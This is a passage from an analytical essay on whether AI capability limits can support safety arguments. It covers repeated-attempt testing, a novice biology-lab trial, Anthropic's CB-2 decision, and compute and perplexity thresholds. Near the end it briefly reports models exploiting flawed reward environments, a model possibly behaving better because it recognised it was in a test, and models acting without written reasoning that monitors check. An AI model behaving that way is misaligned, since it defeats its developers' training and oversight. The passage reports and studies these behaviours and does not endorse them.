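McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total number of tokens. They counted ten attempts as a success if any one of them succeeded. These are the averages over their six models:

| Test | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
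| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Fresh attempts added little on the first three tests, where a model has to build on its earlier work. On TerminalBench, they overtook the single attempt only once the total budget reached between 5 and 10 million tokens. With less than that, each of the ten attempts ran out of tokens before making much progress. Fresh attempts helped much more on the last two tests, where the model only has to answer a question.

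The gain from fresh attempts was smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one, though the comparison used only 12 problems. Newer models seem better at noticing that an approach has failed and trying another without starting again. So an evaluator who repeats a short test many times could still underestimate them.

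### Cost per success

An attacker also pays for failed attempts. Irregular suggests measuring *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A $10 attempt with a 5% chance of success costs $200 per success on average, and one with a 0.5% chance costs $2,000. If the model can't do the task, the cost per success is infinite.

Cost per success helps in choosing a budget for each attempt. Suppose that $2 attempts succeed 1% of the time, $10 attempts 20% and $40 attempts 25%. The costs per success are then $200, $50 and $160. The cost is high when the budget is too small because nearly every attempt stops before it can succeed, and it rises again when the budget is too large because most of the extra money goes to attempts that went wrong long before. AISI and Irregular also found the lowest cost per success at a middle budget in their results on difficult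 tasks.

A cheap, weak model can also have a low cost per success. Brown and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model five attempts at each of 300 software faults, and it repaired 29.6% of them for $10.80 in total, or about 12 cents per repair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one attempt per fault, repaired 26.7% for $51, or about 64 cents per repair. An argument that a weak model can't do something should therefore account for its price, because a cheaper model can make more attempts for the same money.

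Testing what a well-funded user could achieve costs much more. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for a small number of long, realistic trials in which people step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. It puts the cost of one such trial, in which Anthropic had AI agents write a compiler, at about $20,000, and the cost of another, involving an iPhone app, at about $1,000. No evaluator could repeat the compiler trial for every item on a list of threats. But AISI points out that the price per token keeps falling, so what only a rich attacker can afford today may become cheap.

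### Where more compute stopped helping

HealthBench is a set of medical conversations that McFadyen and colleagues graded with criteria written by physicians. All six models' scores levelled off within the benchmark's usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 10 million tokens improved the average score by only about 0.3 points.

This limit may be less firm than it looks, because the models hardly used the extra budget. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row, and nearly every HealthBench run ended that way rather than by running out of tokens. The models also had no tools, so they couldn't look up missing facts, and thinking longer wouldn't supply them. A search tool or a library might have helped more than another million tokens, as a single abstract helped the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

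The table above makes the plateau look even less firm. Ten fresh attempts raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, so the models could often produce a better answer than the one they settled on, but couldn't identify it. Without feedback, they sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. A physician could read ten answers and choose the best, but a layperson probably couldn't, so the plateau protects more against novices than against experts. McFadyen and colleagues mention a small pilot in which a language model recovered much of the loss on some tests by choosing among the answers, so even this gap between novices and experts may close. They also warn that their grader, another language model, may have been unable to distinguish good answers from better ones.

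On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the usual budget to 30 million tokens raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points. The usual budget was already large enough for the models to solve most of the tasks they could solve at all.

More compute doesn't necessarily make up for a weaker model either. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) tests agents on laying out electronic circuits, a job with plenty of automatic checks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.748 using 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 averaged 0.478 using 34.5 million. GLM-5.3 may still have benefited from the extra tokens, since an agent uses more when it is struggling, but the result shows that a large token count can't be taken as a sign of ability.

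*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems over a much wider range, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It compares each system with itself at different budgets on a chess-style rating scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of doing better. As a baseline, if one player makes ten independent attempts and an identical player makes one, the odds are 10 to 1 that the first player has the best result, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds exactly 400 points. All four systems kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then shrank.

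### Time horizons in November 2026

A limit on the length of tasks can quickly go out of date. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon and found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. AISI estimated from METR's later results that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

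Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe as long as its time horizon is below 40 hours. If the best models are at 20 hours and the horizon doubles about every four months, they will reach 40 hours in about four months. They may already have reached it, since the measurements are imprecise. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a METR note on the earlier set of tasks, says that the choice of tasks alone often leaves the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks were long enough to show where that model would begin to fail.

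The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

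Models have improved most where a program can check the result. Their results were weaker on the parts of METR's November tests that needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Repeated attempts are a poor substitute for judgement if a skilled person has to read every one to find out whether any is good. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

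## Hands-on laboratory skill: a gap that AI advice did not fill

Software can check a computer program in seconds, but a laboratory experiment may take days and then fail without showing why. People learn laboratory work largely by doing it. After enough practice, a biologist can see whether cells look healthy and feel how firmly to handle them, but may struggle to explain either to a beginner. Skills that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words are called *tacit knowledge*. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, describes them as partly muscle memory and sense memory, which people learn from mentors rather than from reading.

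This suggests another case where lacking one component, here hands-on skill, limits the outcome. A novice with an AI model has plenty of written advice but lacks the skill to carry it out, so the model can't do much to help the novice make a biological weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, a document supplied the facts that the filtered models were missing, but tacit knowledge is by definition hard to write down.

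### The dispute about tacit knowledge

The historical case for this bound comes mainly from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. Her paper *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) studied past weapons programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that success depended on intangible factors as well as on gathering the necessary information and expertise. Her book of the same name (2015) concludes that such programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent, because money could not easily replace skill and good organisation.

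Part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation is that these programmes worked with living organisms, which behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and to handling. She based her account on archives and on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She doesn't expect AI to remove the barrier. According to George Mason University's summary of her view (2024), new tools create their own problems, which take new expertise to solve.

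Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to document laboratory work on viruses step by step. If someone can write a skill down, it is no longer tacit, and a model can pass it on. Harvard's Belfer Center also expects AI to substitute for "previously tacit knowledge".

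Measuring how much a current model would help a beginner at the bench takes an experiment, because neither side's historical examples show this. The American and Soviet programmes ended before most people had used the internet, and they aimed at weapons that an army could rely on, whereas a terrorist might settle for less. The Norwegian case shows that one person succeeded, but not how many others tried and failed, and it involved chemicals, which are more predictable than living cells.

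### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment so far. From June to August 2025, 153 people worked in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions each. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

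The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers. Before the assignment, all participants had four hours of training in using AI models.

The participants received no laboratory training beyond safety. For each task they were given a goal but no instructions, so they had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. They could attempt the tasks as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

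The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials and were not steps in a single project. The preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
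| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks. Every interval in the table includes 1, the value that would mean no difference between the groups.

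### Signs of a smaller benefit

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (P = 0.025). Over the whole trial, the AI group did so about six days sooner on average.

That P value is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test, because Hong and colleagues tested five tasks without adjusting for multiple tests. If AI made no difference to any of the tasks, and the tests were independent, there would still be up to a 12% chance of at least one result this strong.

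They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. Still, the pattern suggests that AI helped people start the tasks and get further in them, even if it didn't help them finish.

After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. I think a modest benefit is more likely than none, although the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had succeeded.

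### What the null result rules out

When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%. Far fewer people in each group succeeded, so the trial had little power to detect a difference between them.

If AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. For a rise to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. So the trial is weak evidence against a doubling of the completion rate, but fairly good evidence against a much larger increase.

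For an inability argument, the absolute numbers may matter more than the comparison. Of the 77 novices given frontier models, a full laboratory and eight weeks, 73 failed to complete the core tasks. Real conditions would be harder in several ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to join the tasks together. But the trial banned study at home and help from other people, and it stopped after eight weeks, whereas someone determined to succeed could keep practising.

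### Whether manual skill was the obstacle

The results for individual tasks don't fit very well with the idea that the novices failed for lack of tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn sterile technique and how to judge a cell's health from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group grew cells without a teacher or AI. For this task, videos and repeated practice were a reasonable substitute for a mentor.

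Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, a task that depends heavily on information. They had to analyse genetic sequences and choose the right pieces and materials. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, although the planners had expected AI to help most with this task, raising the success rate from 58.5% to 85.5%. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but did not get them right any sooner. Novices had no good way to check the advice, though a specialist might have spotted the errors. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that new tools require new expertise.

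Part of the gap therefore came from the mistakes of 2025 models, and better models should make fewer of them. The best models available for most of the trial were OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. All of these are well behind the models of late 2026, so a repeat of the trial might not give the same result.

Participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, which would often be the easiest way to ask what had gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, the AI group came to think less of the models' help, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

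Participants who used AI more did not clearly do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but it is weak evidence because the interval around the estimate is wide and people may have asked for more help when they were struggling.

Novices gain much more from AI on tasks done entirely on a screen than on lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. Novices with and without access did about equally well only on a test of long written answers. A developer who used only tests like these would probably overestimate how much AI helps a novice in the lab.

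The laboratory trial tested on-screen advice, one possible substitute for experience. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because friendlier interfaces or tools that automate laboratory work could change it. A skilled accomplice would also make up for a novice's lack of hands-on skill. A limit based on that lack of skill applies only to people without such interfaces, tools or accomplices.

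### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of extremely specialised experts. Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached CB-1, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of an earlier model. Anthropic no longer relies on the argument that novices lack the skill to use its models' help.

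This is compatible with the trial, which used older models and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A cautious developer has good reason to apply safeguards before anyone has shown they are needed.

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not reached CB-2. Mythos is the same model as Claude Fable 5.2, but with looser safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply to use it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

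*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card (the developer's safety report) for Mythos 5.2, quotes the main evidence. Participants had 16 hours to write a report, with the model's help, on one of two scenarios that stood in for the real danger. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2. Their estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.

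The reports were quick to produce, but none has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic blames the low scores on "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but it cited research that was only superficially relevant, overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered.

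The conclusion about CB-2 thus rests largely on the model's poor scientific judgement, which is again a single component, and human experts are the obvious substitute for it. The best overall report came from a team of experts, and even they scored no higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is some support for Anthropic's conclusion. But they had only 16 hours, while the team that CB-2 describes has ample resources and could spend months correcting the model's mistakes. The exercise was too short to show how far such a team would get.

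The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 raised a similar concern about one of Anthropic's automated tests, which gave the model a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50. They estimated that the human participants had received 2 to 10 times the resources. They agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but objected that the decision depended on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts and that no outside group had checked it.

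### Whether the tests would catch a sudden change

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic about CB-2. He thinks this small improvement probably didn't cross the threshold, but he doubts the method. Each new model scores a little higher than the last, and Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would trigger the threshold. He expects someone will one day find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

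Gradual progress could end in a jump in the chance of success. Suppose an outcome needs five independent abilities, and a team using a model has a 90% chance of getting each of the first four right but only a 5% chance with the fifth, judgement. The team's chance of success is 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3%. If a better model or a clever way of using the old one raises the chance for judgement to 50%, the chance of success rises to about 33%. The average of the five chances rises only from 73% to 82%, which would look like ordinary progress.

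Such a jump is harder to notice in biology than in hacking. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that AI's biological risks are harder to observe and measure than its cyber risks, for which experts had a better-defined threshold to watch. Hacking tests have a clear pass or fail result, whereas evaluators of biological risk have to grade written plans.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the two thresholds and adding warning levels between them, based on which bottlenecks have eased. In the example, this would draw attention to the fifth ability as soon as it began to improve. The proposal would work only if experts knew which steps were the bottlenecks, and they can be badly wrong about that, as the planners of the laboratory trial were about assembling DNA.

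## Rules that limit training compute or perplexity

Warning levels for biology would depend on experts grading a finished model, and experts can disagree. Legislators have mostly preferred to use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which developers can estimate before training begins. Developers have extra duties for models trained with more than a set amount. The single-component bound behind such a rule is that a model trained with less compute is unlikely to be dangerous enough to need the same attention.

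### What the thresholds trigger

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

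California's SB 53 (2025) sets its threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations. A developer that releases a model above the threshold must publish a report about it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. If the developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, it must also publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks.

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity. About 29,000 such chips would reach California's threshold in 100 days, and about 2,900 would reach the European one. Universities and small companies rarely have that many, so the rules mostly don't apply to them.

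SB 53 and the AI Act both count the computation used for fine-tuning as well as for the original training. SB 53 also mentions reinforcement learning, and a recital of the AI Act mentions generating synthetic training data. Neither law counts the computation used to run the model after release.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) observes that governments largely assumed that more *pretraining* leads to more advanced abilities. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that compute is also practical to regulate, because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. It would be much harder to write a law around a dangerous ability itself, such as being able to help a terrorist.

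The European Commission can put a model below the compute threshold in the systemic-risk class because of its benchmark results or number of users, for example, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong there. SB 53 gives California no similar power over individual models.

### Running a smaller model for longer

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in his 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that these thresholds lose much of their value if developers get new abilities from *inference*, the running of a finished model. The hacking tests with larger token budgets showed that a model can often do more when it works for longer, so a model trained below a threshold might match one trained above it.

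Using more compute per task is a better substitute for training compute when someone needs the ability less often. Suppose one model took 10²⁶ operations to train and uses 10¹⁷ on each task. A smaller model took 2 × 10²⁵ to train and can match it by using 100 times as many operations per task, or 10¹⁹. The smaller model uses fewer operations in total until about 8 million tasks. A company with a billion customers would therefore be better off with the large model, but an attacker who needs a thousand successful tasks would do far better with the small one. A limit on training compute would hardly affect that attacker.

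Ord also finds this shift somewhat reassuring. If a dangerous ability needs a lot of inference, few people can afford to use it at first, and a stolen or downloaded model is less useful to someone without many chips.

Developers can also use inference inside training, which Ord treats separately. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero searched ahead for good moves, then trained its network to choose those moves without searching, so the next search started from a stronger player. Language-model developers can similarly train on a model's best worked answers. This computation should count towards both legal thresholds if developers report it honestly.

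### Better algorithms and stronger teachers

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Epoch AI calls this an increase in "software efficiency" and estimates it by comparing the capability of frontier models with the compute that went into them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

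If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would need only 10²⁵ a little over two years later. Across the range of estimated halving times, this tenfold drop would take from about 17 months to almost four years. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models, even if nobody tries to evade it. The AI Act allows the Commission to change its threshold as algorithms improve. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year from 2027, but leaves the change to the legislature.

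A third substitute is to train a small model on a stronger model's outputs (*distillation*). The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Training the model directly with reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition to 47.0%. Fine-tuning the same model instead on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from DeepSeek's much larger model R1, raised its score to 72.6%.

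Pretraining the Qwen model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is well under the European threshold, and fine-tuning added very little. Distillation needs a stronger teacher, so it is better at spreading an ability than at creating one, but the teacher can also be under the threshold. R1, the teacher here, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, because only some of its parameters are active for any one token.

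### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds generally accept all this. Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and say that regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. They want regulators to use it as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study. On this view, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations isn't necessarily dangerous.

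This is a good answer to the complaint that the rules burden harmless large models, since a few unnecessary tests cost little compared with the model itself. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the rules miss dangerous small models. If a law requires nothing below the threshold, a small dangerous model never gets the closer study, and the filter has the same effect as a claim that small models are safe. The European rule is less vulnerable to this problem because the Commission has another way to bring a model under it.

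This problem became much more concrete in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, says that he credited much of the recent progress to algorithms. He added that, because of the 10²⁶ threshold, the rules had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

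The disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic's best models are below the threshold. In the discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" is compatible with Mythos and Fable having exceeded it. Anthropic would remain subject to SB 53 if even one model had crossed the threshold, though the duty to publish a report at release applies only to models that cross it. But the totals do include reinforcement learning, so they don't leave out compute from that later stage of training.

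backslashN worries more about international agreements. One plan would have allowed labs to publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If a frontier model needs fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many more clusters are large enough.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a tenfold cut offsets a little over two years of algorithmic improvement. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold again, and each cut would extend the rules to more small developers.

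### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has suggested measuring what pretraining achieves rather than how much compute it takes. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up.

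The suggested metric came from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published eight days earlier. *Perplexity* is a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards modern AI as mostly a way of using a good text predictor.

Suppose a text continues with three particular tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 just before seeing each one. Multiplied together, these make 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. The model's perplexity is 4, which means that it was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

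perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called *log-perplexity* or the pretraining loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's log-perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

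OpenAI may not be far from that range. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI has an unreleased model with a log-perplexity of 0.732. If the faster rate continued, its successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

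In early 2025, Caputo reported growing evidence that pretraining was "hitting a wall", so rules based on pretraining seemed to target a method in decline. The 2026 figures suggest that this conclusion was premature, at least at OpenAI. Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in OpenAI's graph comes from the company's measurement method, because the test text was a small sample of its own code and recent models train more heavily on code.

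A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute limit because it accounts for better pretraining algorithms, which lower perplexity for the same amount of compute. Pachocki proposes that labs commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks to using the loss as a limit.

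Perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's detailed Chinese account of the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
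| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Three Claude Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025 also had the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

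Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's log-perplexity would have delayed GPT-4.5 but allowed most of the progress made in those years.

Perplexity also doesn't account for test-time compute. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's perplexity stays the same when it reasons in writing before it answers. A perplexity limit therefore blocks gains from better pretraining algorithms, but developers can still use longer reasoning, reinforcement learning and distillation.

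Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make a model's perplexity worse than it needs to be. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing Z, so its perplexity is infinite if the test text includes one, even though the model could be extremely capable.

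A milder version would be harder to notice. Suppose a harmless symbol makes up one in 200 tokens of the test text, and a developer gets its model to assign that symbol a probability of one in a million. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the trick can add as much as 13.8/200, or 0.069, to the log-perplexity. That is more than twice the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model, and the new model might be no worse at anything customers care about.

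Developers wouldn't need to cheat on purpose. 机器之心 lists ordinary choices that raise the loss without weakening the finished model, such as a different schedule for the last part of training or a different training objective. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by letting it rise. Hiding ability on a test of the finished product has a bigger downside, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about it.

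Even honestly reported perplexities may not be comparable. If two models compress a passage equally well but one splits it into 50 tokens and the other into 25, the first might have a perplexity of 4 and the second 16, because the second has to predict twice as much text at each step. Measuring per character is a fairly easy fix. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could assemble a shared set of test texts without much trouble.

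A subtler problem is that a more accurate predictor can have a higher perplexity, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. Suppose one model's top choice is right for 80% of tokens, and it gives the right token a probability of 0.6 in those cases and 0.3 in the rest. A second model's top choice is right for 90% of tokens, and it gives the right token a probability of 0.99 in those cases but only 0.001 in the rest. The first model has a perplexity of about 1.91 and the second about 2.01, because confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply.

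### Whether a cap would make training riskier

The third objection is that if a rule restricts only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, each with its own way of rewarding success, and a model can learn to exploit a badly designed one. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, says Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

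Anthropic also compared four models given the same later stages of training. In automated audits, the misalignment score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This suggests that a stronger pretrained model learns more from alignment training. But the comparison covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 might have behaved better because it was also the best at recognising that it was in a test. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

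There is also a serious argument for limiting pretraining. 机器之心 reports that as OpenAI's pretraining improved, its models could do more tasks without written reasoning, one of the main things people and monitoring systems check for bad behaviour. Kaplan accepts this, but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. He thinks limiting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted is the greater risk. Neither company has published a direct comparison of the two dangers, so this remains a judgement.

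At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The delay is compatible with the objection if staff work on security and alignment in the meantime, as Anthropic says they will, but a perplexity limit alone wouldn't require that.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Pachocki acknowledged that advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing labs are weaknesses of his proposal, and he wanted measurements besides perplexity. Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and also measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the companies, where they could test unreleased models.

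### How much a perplexity cap could slow progress

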